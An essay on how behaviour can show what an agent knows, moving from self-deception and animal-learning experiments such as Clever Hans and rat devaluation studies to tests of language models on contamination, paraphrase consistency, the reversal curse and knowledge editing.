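Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a definite answer to whether the husband believes his wife is having an affair. On his view, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, feel and act in certain ways, and the husband has only some of these dispositions. He is therefore in between believing it and not believing it, much as a man who is losing his hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

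Tim may still know about the affair, rather than being in between knowing and not knowing. If knowledge is a capacity, as Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest, he seems to have it, however inconsistently he uses the information. Their survey loosely fits this view, since more people said that he knows about the affair than that he believes there is one.

This account predicts that the husband's behaviour will stay mixed, and that people who are told everything he does will still disagree about what he believes. It makes no prediction about the deposit unless we know more about his dispositions. Timothy Chan and Darrell Rowbottom offer a more specific alternative, in which a self-deceiver's confidence rises and falls. An unexplained bill destroys the husband's trust, his distress makes him look for signs of affection, and those signs restore his trust. On their account, he should be more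 willing to drive along Mill Street after a happy weekend than after opening a credit card statement. In-between belief doesn't by itself predict this difference.

### Failing to recognise one's own voice

Some psychologists have looked in the laboratory for self-deception that involves contradictory beliefs. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) set four criteria for it. A person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, and be unaware of one of them, and this unawareness must have a motive.

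Gur and Sackeim played people recordings of voices and asked whether each voice was their own. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, as they tend to do on hearing their own voice. Some people said a recording of themselves was someone else, but their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise their own voice. Gur and Sackeim took the answer as evidence that these people believed the voice was someone else's, and the skin response as evidence that they also believed it was their own.

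To test for a motive, they compared people who had just failed with people who had just succeeded. They expected people who had failed to find their own voices less welcome. As predicted, the failure group made more mistakes about their own voices, and the success group made more mistakes about other people's.

Mele objects that the skin response may not show a belief. The body may react to a familiar voice on less evidence than a person needs to recognise it, and the response would then come from what Stich called a subdoxastic state. Sackeim accepted in 1988 that the physiological evidence was unclear on this point. In another experiment, William Douglas and Kevin Gibbins got similar results with the voices of acquaintances. The response to one's own voice may therefore show only that it sounds familiar, which a person can notice without believing that the voice is theirs. In *Voice recognition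 and self-deception* (1985), Gibbins and Douglas maintained that the results can be explained without self-deception.

The comparison between success and failure doesn't establish a hidden belief either. People who have just failed may need more convincing before they say "that's me", as Kunda's heavy consumers needed more convincing about caffeine. This would explain why they miss their own voices more often, and a more sensitive bodily response would explain why their skin still reacts. Even if the skin response comes from a state that identifies the speaker, the experiment shows only one of that state's effects. To show that people knew the voice was theirs, an experimenter would have to find them using that information for something else.

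PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes an experiment in which skin conductance was highest when people were actively deceiving, lowest when they were telling the truth, and in between when they were unsure how well they had performed. The researchers connect this middle level with self-deception, but skin conductance rises for many other reasons, and people may sweat a little more just because they are unsure.

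### Cold water and a healthy heart

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, then exercised and repeated the test. Between the tests, they were told that there were two types of heart, one of which led to more illness and an earlier death. Some were told that people with the healthier type could tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and others that they could tolerate it for less time.

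Many of the students kept their arm in the water for longer or shorter, whichever would suggest a healthy heart. Doing so couldn't make their hearts healthier, and if they did it on purpose, it wasn't good evidence about their hearts either, so they had a reason not to notice what they were doing. Most denied having tried to change their result. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many believed they had not tried while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had.

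Mele accepts that many of the students tried to change their results and sincerely denied it, but he sees no need for the second belief. Their desire for a healthy heart, and their belief that a longer or shorter time in the water would be a sign of one, are enough to explain what they did. He compares them with Ann, who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. Her desire for their love influences her without her believing, even unconsciously, that it does. The students could also have told themselves that nobody can control how much pain they can stand.

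Lazar replies that a person who does something for a reason must recognise, at some level, that the action is of the kind the reason supports. I may not know whether selfishness or principle made me refuse to help a friend, but I know that I refused. If the students kept their arms in the water to change their results, they must have recognised that they were changing them. This is a fair point if they acted for that reason, but the wish for a healthy heart might instead have changed how bearable the cold seemed, and they could then have decided when to take their arms out in the same way as they had the first time.

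One commentary critical of Mele's article also cites hypnosis as evidence of contradictory beliefs. In a study by Comey and Kirsch, 134 people seemed unable to bend an arm after a suggestion that it had become rigid. Afterwards, 62 of them said both that they had tried to bend it and that they could have bent it if they had really wanted to. But both statements may be true of someone who tried half-heartedly, so these people may not have contradicted themselves.

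### A state that helps to hide itself

None of these experiments shows that people can know something and hide it from themselves. But if the husband does know about the affair, his case raises a problem for the idea that knowledge must combine with an agent's other beliefs and desires. His state combines with his desire for a sound marriage and his belief that the car is in Mill Street on Thursdays, so he goes another way and can continue to deny the affair. *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* quotes a passage in which Jean-Paul Sartre says that such a person would have to know the truth "very exactly" in order to conceal it.

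A careful detour may require only suspicion. To work out which street to avoid, the husband needs to believe only that *if* his wife is having an affair, her car will be in Mill Street. Someone who merely suspects an affair can believe this and plan just as precisely. The number of things he does to avoid the truth also doesn't settle whether he knows it. He might throw away bills unopened, change the subject at dinner and stop answering his friend's calls, but all of this serves the single aim of not finding out.

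If knowledge required conscious access to the information, the husband would not count as knowing. But neither would the man with the failing business. He does seem to know that it is failing, because he uses the information to protect his money as well as his peace of mind.

A better requirement is that the state can guide actions with aims other than concealing it. The husband would meet this requirement if he opened a separate bank account, or found reasons not to pay even a small deposit, while still insisting that his wife was faithful. Knowledge would explain such behaviour better than slight suspicion would, especially if he gave up a lot by acting this way. If all he did was take the long way home, we would have no comparable evidence.

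He might still be able to use the information for other things but never do so, because his wish to avoid the truth always prevails. Evans tests for belief by asking what the agent would do if he wanted something different, and that test then becomes hard to apply. In real life, the husband's wishes will often change because of new evidence, such as his wife announcing that she is leaving. But suppose he fell in love with someone else, which would teach him nothing new about his wife. If he told a lawyer the next morning where her car would be on Thursday, without going back over the old bills, that would be much better evidence that he had known all along than anything he might say afterwards.

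## Tests of knowledge in animals and people

Experimenters can make the same kind of change that tested the imagined husband, whose wishes changed while his information stayed the same. They let an agent learn something, change one thing that a knower would take into account, and see whether the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly without further training.

Suppose Ada takes the tunnel all week because she knows the bridge is closed, while her neighbour takes it because he always has. Nobody watching them drive to work could tell which of them knew about the bridge. On Friday they both hear on the radio that the tunnel is closed. Ada heads for the next crossing upstream, and her neighbour heads for the bridge. The report didn't mention the bridge, so the difference probably comes from something Ada had already learned.

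The radio report changed one of Ada's other beliefs. An experimenter could instead change what she wants, perhaps by offering a prize for a photograph of an empty road, which ought to send her to the bridge. The experimenter could change the task by asking her to plan a colleague's delivery round, or remove a cue. If Ada turns off only when she sees a diversion sign, she will drive straight on once the sign is gone. The city could also reopen the bridge, and we could see whether she goes back to it after the newspaper reports the reopening. Changing the fact or the cue shows what Ada's behaviour depends on, while changing the desire, the task or another belief shows how widely she can use what she has learned.

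Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, argues that results are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and come from a *severe test*, a procedure that can show the hypothesis is false if it is. Watching Ada drive to work on Monday is not a severe test of whether she knows about the bridge, because her neighbour would pass the same test.

Even a well-chosen change can be hard to interpret on its own. Ada may have gone upstream because she wanted a longer drive. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and the other way round. Bennett's earlier essay, *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990), concludes that we can interpret an animal's behaviour only by studying it across a whole class of situations.

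### Clever Hans

In 1904 crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to watch Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his right forefoot. His owner, a retired schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him. Hans also appeared to read, identify musical notes and spell words by tapping the row and column of each letter in a table. He often answered strangers correctly, so von Osten seemed unlikely to be cheating.

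The psychologist Oskar Pfungst began by changing what the questioner knew. He showed Hans cards with numbers on them in such a way that nobody present could see the number, then repeated the test with a questioner who could. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, gives these results:

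| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row of cards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

(For the written words, the questioner in the right-hand column could see the words but did not know where in the row each one was.)

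Hans got a few answers right in the right-hand column because he tended to tap three times whatever the question, and three was sometimes the right number. In a separate calendar test he got 4 dates out of 14 right, but his keeper happened to be present and knew which days those dates fell on. When Pfungst asked about more remote dates, the keeper no longer knew the answers and Hans got them wrong.

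Pfungst then had Hans wear large blinders. The horse answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain his failures. He also tried hard to see the questioner, but never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to be counting.

The signal turned out to be a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people involuntarily bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upwards, and he stopped.

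Badly controlled versions of the same test had suggested the opposite. With smaller blinders, Pfungst couldn't always tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly saw nobody, and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Counting the doubtful tests as unseen would have raised his score without sight to about 53% and made sight look unnecessary. Von Osten thought Hans could hear questions people spoke silently to themselves. When he blocked the supposed sound, 95% of the answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst couldn't reproduce this, and Hans did just as well when Pfungst didn't put the question to himself at all. Von Osten's own expectations seem to have produced his results.

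Hans's taps reliably matched the right answers, but he relied on cues from people who knew them. He may have known that a jerk of the head meant he should stop, or the movement may simply have triggered the end of his tapping. To find out, an experimenter would have to change what Hans wanted and see whether he responded differently to the movement.

### Making the reward unwelcome

In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson made this kind of change with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects food. Alternatively, it may have a *habit*, in which seeing the lever triggers the press and past food has merely strengthened the connection. In either case, the rat will press again tomorrow. *Investigating habits* describes how Adams separated the two possibilities:

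1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food.
2. The rats eat the same food away from this task and receive an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them feel sick, so they come to dislike the food.
3. The rats return to the lever, but pressing it now produces nothing.

Rats with moderate training press less in the third stage than rats that still like the food. The food tray has to be empty in this stage, because otherwise the rats could learn during the test that pressing produces food they now dislike. With no food to learn from, they must be combining what they learned about the lever in the first stage with what they learned about the food in the second.

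In 1981, Adams and Dickinson gave rats two foods, one that they earned by pressing a lever and another that arrived whatever they did. The rats pressed significantly less if the experimenters had paired the earned food with sickness than if they had paired the free food with it. This suggests that feeling sick did not merely put the rats off everything connected with the experiment.

The result changes with long practice. In 1982 Adams reported that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food was devalued, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Their behaviour had become a habit, although before the devaluation an observer might have thought they knew the lever better than the other rats did.

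Dickinson suggested that these rats had lost, rather than stopped using, their knowledge that pressing brought food, because an animal that presses constantly no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press. A 2011 experiment with preschool children by Ulrike Klossek and colleagues fits this idea. The children learned two actions that each played a different cartoon clip, then watched one of the clips until they were tired of it. Those who had been free to choose between the actions during training now preferred the one that played the other clip, while those who had practised the actions one at a time used both equally.

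But in 2003 Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily switched off a small frontal brain region in rats that had been trained for a long time, and the rats again pressed less for devalued food. They had not learned anything new about the lever, so they probably still had the knowledge and the habit had been masking it. Both explanations may be right for different animals or kinds of training.

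Continued pressing doesn't always show a habit, because the animal may still want the reward. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a weak devaluation can lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. This is a particular risk with people, who may still want crisps after eating a large bowl of them. The same problem may partly explain why researchers have struggled to produce habits in people through long practice. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

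*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a gentler procedure that avoids some of these problems. On one day the experimenters let mice drink their fill of the flavour they had been working for, and on another day a different flavour. They checked that the mice drank equal amounts of each. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other, which fullness alone can't explain.

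An animal may also fail the test because it has not yet learned enough. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were insensitive to devaluation both at the start of training and after a lot of it. Early on, the rats also chose less selectively between familiar and unfamiliar levers. The later change to habit is incomplete, since both ways of controlling an action are present early and late in training, according to *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, which reviews the work on mammals. It is therefore better to ask how much a rat's pressing depends on the food's value than whether the rat passes or fails.

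### Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria

Unlike devaluation, which changes what the rat wants, *contingency degradation* changes whether the rat's action makes a difference. Suppose that food follows 10% of a rat's presses and never comes otherwise. The experimenter then starts delivering food just as often when the rat isn't pressing. Food still follows 10% of presses, so a habit that depends only on this pairing should persist. But pressing no longer improves the rat's chances of getting food, which are now 10% whether it presses or not. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals become less likely to press after such a change, and concludes that they keep track of how actions and outcomes are related.

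Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if it meets two criteria. The action must depend on its causal connection to the outcome, which is evidence of belief, and on the outcome's current value, which is evidence of desire. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* tested both criteria in the same rats, which had learned to press a lever and to push a tilting device. The rats chose between the two actions after the experimenters had devalued an outcome, and again after the experimenters had degraded the connection between an action and its outcome.

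The belief criterion excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger tested chicks with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so that running towards the bowl drove it away and walking away soon brought it within reach. The chicks mostly kept running after the bowl. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that this might still be rational, since the chicks reached the food about 30% of the time, perhaps often enough to maintain a belief that approaching works.

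Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with results from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. When pecking began to cancel the food, the pigeon gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking brought food, the trials in which it got food by holding back should have weakened that belief. Instead, those trials restored the pecking. This is good evidence that the sight of the signal controlled the bird directly.

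Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, because a change in some other assumption can always explain away the result. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example of how a test could go wrong. Suppose rats have learned to get sugar solution while hungry, and an experimenter makes them thirsty instead. Their behaviour changes only if they have previously tried both the solution and dry pellets while thirsty, even though one would expect thirst to make them want the solution more than the pellets. Without that experience, the rats may know how to get the solution but not how good it will be when they are thirsty. An experimenter who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that they were acting from habit.

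A rat could also pass the test, by pressing less after the food loses its value, without any belief about what pressing does. It may approach the lever because it has come to associate the lever with food, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal, and this attraction also weakens when the food is devalued. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports that rats given MK-801, a drug that can disrupt the storage of memories, still responded to changes in the food's value but seemed less sensitive to whether pressing produced the food.

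In 1996 Dickinson and three colleagues trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When the experimenters made one food less appealing, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. An attraction to the pole can't explain this difference, because the rats pushed the same pole for both foods.

Unlike Evans's rat, rats that pass these tests use their information differently depending on what they want. Whether this amounts to belief depends on how much more we require. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, holds that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they can act for reasons of their own in one context without being able to use the same information in general inference. That seems a fair description of a rat at a lever. The tests give good evidence that the rat can combine one fact with one desire, but they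 don't show whether it could use the fact for anything besides getting food.

### Learning that waits for a reason

A rat may also have learned something it has had no reason to use. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and made fewer errors each day. A second group never found any. The third found food only from day 11 onwards.

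According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Ormrod (2008) notes that the third group later did better than those rats. By day 12 they had found food only once, and a single meal can't have taught them the whole route. They must have been learning during the ten days when they seemed to be wandering. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. For most of the experiment the third group behaved like the second, so an observer who counted errors on day 10 would have missed what both groups had learned.

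The rats, like Ada on her day off, had no use yet for what they knew. So when an animal performs badly, an experimenter has to ask whether it had anything to gain by performing well.

The result doesn't show what the rats had learned. Tolman thought they had formed a *cognitive map* of the maze, but they might have learned a series of turns and followed it more carefully once there was food. Tolman and Honzik ran another experiment to distinguish these possibilities. Rats learned a short, a medium and a long route to food, and the short and medium routes shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked the short route near its start, the rats took the medium one. When they blocked the shared stretch instead, most rats went straight to the long route, though the medium one had always been their second choice. They seemed to have worked out that one obstacle closed both routes. Later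 attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results, which depended partly on how the maze was built.

### Understanding and rote success in people

People can follow instructions and explain their answers, but they may have memorised a correct explanation. A new kind of problem is often a better test of understanding.

The psychologist Max Wertheimer describes a test of pupils' knowledge in *Productive Thinking* (1945). He visited a class that had just learned to find the area of a parallelogram. The pupils dropped a perpendicular line from each upper corner, extended the base, and multiplied the base by the height. They solved one problem after another correctly. Wertheimer then drew a parallelogram standing on a short side, so that the usual lines fell in unfamiliar places. Some pupils protested that they hadn't learned that yet. Others drew the lines anyway and couldn't make sense of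 the result. A few turned the paper round and solved the problem.

The method works because the triangle at one end of the figure fits exactly into the gap at the other, making a rectangle. Someone who sees this can turn the figure round, or find the area of other shapes that have a bump on one side and a matching hollow on the other. Wertheimer also used shapes in which the pieces didn't match. A pupil who had learned to cut and move pieces whatever the shape would get the matching ones right, but only a pupil who understood why the method works would also see that it fails on the others.

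Failure to transfer is harder to interpret. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also damage the healthy tissue it passes through. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people find this unaided. About 30% do if they have first read about a general who sends small groups of soldiers along different roads to meet at a fortress. When the experimenter adds that the story may help, about 75% do.

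The hint doesn't say how the story helps, so it is a fair reminder. Many of the students who failed without it had evidently understood the story well enough to solve the problem but hadn't thought to use it. A pupil who fails Wertheimer's test may likewise need only a suggestion to look at the figure differently. If several such suggestions don't help, it becomes more likely that the pupil learned only the procedure.

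### What success can exclude

Each of these tests makes some explanations of success unlikely and leaves others standing.

| Test | What success makes unlikely | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present knows the answer | Signals from the questioner | Memorised answers |
| Devaluation | A habit that ignores the outcome | An attraction to the lever that fades with the food's appeal |
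| Contingency degradation | A habit that lasts as long as food follows the action | Fresh learning during the change itself |
| Food added late in a maze | Learning that depends on food | A memorised series of turns |
| A new kind of problem | A procedure that works only for the old kind | Practice on the "new" kind somewhere else |

How new a problem is depends on what the agent has done before. *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires* (Epstein, 1987) discusses pigeons given a version of a famous problem for chimpanzees, in which a banana hangs out of reach and a box stands nearby. Pigeons with the right training could solve it in a minute or two. Those that had learned to peck the banana but not to climb failed to climb, and those that had learned to push the box but never towards a target pushed it about aimlessly. The successful birds' training therefore explains part of what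 might otherwise have looked like sudden insight. It doesn't show that they understood nothing, because people also solve new problems by combining things they already know how to do.

Apes and ravens have chosen tools that they would need only later, which looks like planning. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) describes simulations in which a simple learning model reproduced the main patterns in two studies of this behaviour. The model learns the likely value of each situation, partly from the situations that tend to follow it, and chooses accordingly, without any explicit plan. The paper concludes that associative learning can't be ruled out as an explanation of the animals' success.

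This conclusion is right, but an explanation in terms of associations doesn't automatically exclude knowledge. If a state counts as knowledge because of its functional role, associations might fill that role, just as brain cells do. The associative explanation is a real rival only if it predicts that the animal will fail on some further change that a knower would cope with. Halina's standard applies to the rival too. She argues that experiments have severely tested the hypothesis that animals understand what others see or want, but not the alternatives on which they respond only to others' behaviour or to simpler features of the scene. Results that fit an alternative aren't necessarily good evidence for it.

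No list of tests can by itself rule out the possibility that a subject works like Block's lookup-table machine. If its builder had foreseen the devalued food, the blocked maze and the tilted parallelogram, the machine would have a suitable response stored for each. We can dismiss this explanation for Adams's rats because we know a good deal about their past. Before the test, they had never had the chance to press a lever for food they already disliked, and none of their ancestors had ever seen a lever, so it is hard to see where a stored response could have come from. The argument is weaker for a pupil who may have practised tilted parallelograms at home. To rule that out, we would need to know what the pupil had practised or invent a problem that nobody had set before.

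## Tests of what language models do with what they have learned

A right answer from a language model is weaker evidence of knowledge than the same answer from a pupil, because the model may have read nearly every published problem, often with the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) nevertheless say in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that a model has mastered a fact if it can correctly answer the corresponding question. Other researchers set stricter tests, in which they reword the question, ask what follows from the answer, or check whether the model acts on it. These tests use only inputs and outputs, so they also work on commercial models whose developers keep the internals secret.

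### What a score can hide

Developers usually report a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Suppose two models each get 720 out of 1,000 questions right. The first worked out all 720 answers, while the second had memorised 300 answers from websites and got 60% of the remaining 700 right. The second model will do worse on new questions. Researchers call the presence of test questions in the training text *contamination*.

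*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, are widely available online. That doesn't show that any model memorised them, so the researchers also gave six models 100 of the questions in three versions: the original, a rephrased version, and one that described the main people or things without naming them. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on the two new versions. The rephrased version is the better test of contamination, because the third version also requires the model to work out what each description refers to.

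Researchers can also write new questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models did several percentage points worse on the new problems because contamination had inflated their benchmark scores, but the strongest did about as well as before.

A low score can mislead too. Millière and Buckner use a distinction from cognitive science between *performance*, what a system does on a task, and *competence*, the ability behind it. A model may have the ability but fail because the question requires an awkward format or contains irrelevant text. A model's answers to several related questions are more informative than a single score, because their pattern can show what its right answers depend on.

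### The same fact in other words

The least demanding test compares two ways of asking for the same fact. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, both from 2025. They used one of the 13, GPT-4.1-mini, to paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and discarded paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning. They also removed the randomness from the models' choice of words, so only the wording of the question could change the answer.

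Grading models on their most frequent result across all the wordings, instead of their answers to the original questions, never changed average accuracy by more than 7.3 percentage points, but individual grades changed much more. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on a benchmark of common misconceptions under both methods, yet the two grades differed on 23% of the questions, and the gains and losses cancelled out. For GPT-4.1, the grades differed on 9% of the questions in the same benchmark and 3% in school arithmetic. Larger models were generally more consistent, and writing out reasoning also helped.

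Faghih and colleagues take a right answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. This seems too generous, since a model that guesses with a one-in-five chance of success will get at least one of ten wordings right 89% of the time. Requiring a right answer to every wording is too strict, because a single bad paraphrase can make a model that has the knowledge fail. Human checkers agreed that 92–98% of the paraphrases asked for exactly the same thing. If 4% did not, about a third of sets of ten would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. But Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions after stricter checks.

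They also asked models to paraphrase a question before answering it. Six of the seven models then gave more right answers to questions about obscure facts. But GPT-3.5 mainly guessed more often. It declined to answer much less often, so its right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found no significant effect of phrasing in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The two results are compatible because this study compared overall performance on two sets of phrasings, which can miss changes that cancel out.

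A model can be consistent without knowing the facts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a test in which a model answers a factual question asked alone and then as part of a longer request. The model counts as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong, so a model that got everything wrong would be perfectly consistent.

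People also sometimes fail to recall things they know. In 1923 the psychologist Warner Brown asked students to list as many American states as they could, and then to do it again half an hour later. Their second lists included states that they had left out of the first, which they had presumably known all along. Similarly, a model's failure to answer some wordings of a question doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge.

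### The reversal curse

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can usually say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often couldn't do this. The researchers invented 30 people and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of a fact about each, always with the name before the description. For another 30 people, the description came first.

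| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

When the researchers prompted the model with a description it had learned after a name, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better. But models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so they could draw the inference, but not from a fact they had stored in training.

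Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't identify him as her son. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. But models without such training showed the same pattern.

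The gap is much smaller in recent models. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested whether each model could complete each fact when given the passage before it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro completed 95–98% of the facts. They then asked the models about each fact in both directions, without the passage. When GPT-5 answered immediately, it correctly answered questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction, and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned first, the gap shrank from nine points to two.

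Reasoning supplies no new information, so it works rather like the friend's phone call that reminded Ada of the bridge. It helped models designed to reason at length recover 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to produce immediately, but no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't seemed to store. This is fairly good evidence that something had masked the stored facts. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

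They also found that models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when given a list of answers to choose from. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But the models could get the same result with the association in only one direction. Suppose a model has learned where Oasis first played, and a question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can use the direction it learned to recall where Oasis first played and see that it matches.

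Without a list, a model can do something similar by thinking of likely names and recalling what it has learned about each. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model that learned during training to check candidates this way. It did better on reversals than a model without such reasoning, but not as well as when the facts were in the prompt.

*The Reversal Curse* suggests that models fail to learn the general pattern that "A is B" makes "B is A" likely. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes this failure to the fixed order in which models predict text, and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversals from almost nothing to 50% by changing the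 training data. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found signs that models trained to answer both ways had stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, these models have two narrow states, whereas Davies's condition of causal systematicity requires one state behind both answers.

People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as GPT-3's. The gap in GPT-5 therefore looks fairly ordinary by human standards, unlike the near-zero scores of 2023.

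### What follows from a new fact

When Ada learned that the bridge was closed, she also changed her estimate of how long her drive would take. To test whether language models do the same, researchers change one fact in a model and check whether related answers change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark for this. For example, a researcher might edit a model's parameters so that it answers "Anna" when asked who Ben's sister is. The table shows what else should follow from that edit, and how often it did after 100 edits with each of three methods, according to *SUIT* (2025).

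| Question after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sister of Benjamin Smith (Ben's full name)? | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Who is Anna's brother? | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Where does Ben's sister work? | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Who is the sister of the team's captain (who is Ben)? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Where was Ben born? (This should not change.) | 60% | 50% | 22% |

With the two better methods, the model always gave the new fact when Ben was called by another name, but it usually failed to give what the fact implied about Anna. If a person answered like this, we would suspect they had learned only what to say when somebody mentioned Ben.

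Accuracy should fall somewhat when a question takes several steps, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models do worse as the number of steps grows. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would get a four-step question right only 66% of the time, even if it used the new fact perfectly. But errors adding up over the steps can't explain a score of 0% on a two-step question.

The editing method may be at fault. It changes a few settings but leaves everything the model learned about Ben's family from other texts unchanged. Models did better on the RippleEdits benchmark when the new fact was put in the prompt than when their settings were edited. So the results are better evidence about editing than about what models do with facts they learn in the ordinary way.

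*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary learning. The researchers trained models on new facts, then asked them to apply the facts, combine them with others, or reason about what would follow if things were different. Ada needed to read the notice only once, but models that had seen only the same statement repeated showed a large gap in accuracy. Training on restatements, questions and implications narrowed it to three or four points. Varied questions and paraphrases helped even when the training included no worked applications, so the models had not simply memorised the conclusions.

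People don't always revise everything that depends on a fact either. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. The participants first read that a cupboard contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. They remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the smoke or the explosions. They had accepted the correction but kept inferences based on the earlier report, much as an edited model may do.

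### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also state a general idea correctly and then fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

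Exams for people rely on a few well-chosen questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call *keystones*. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so someone who answers all the keystones correctly has probably understood it. If models misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, they can pass the same exam without understanding it. The researchers call such cases *potemkins*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

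Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise, produce or edit examples. The failure rates were 55% for recognising examples, 40% for producing them and 40% for editing them. The researchers scaled the 55% figure so that 100% stands for guessing between two answers, which means the models actually misclassified about 27% of the examples.

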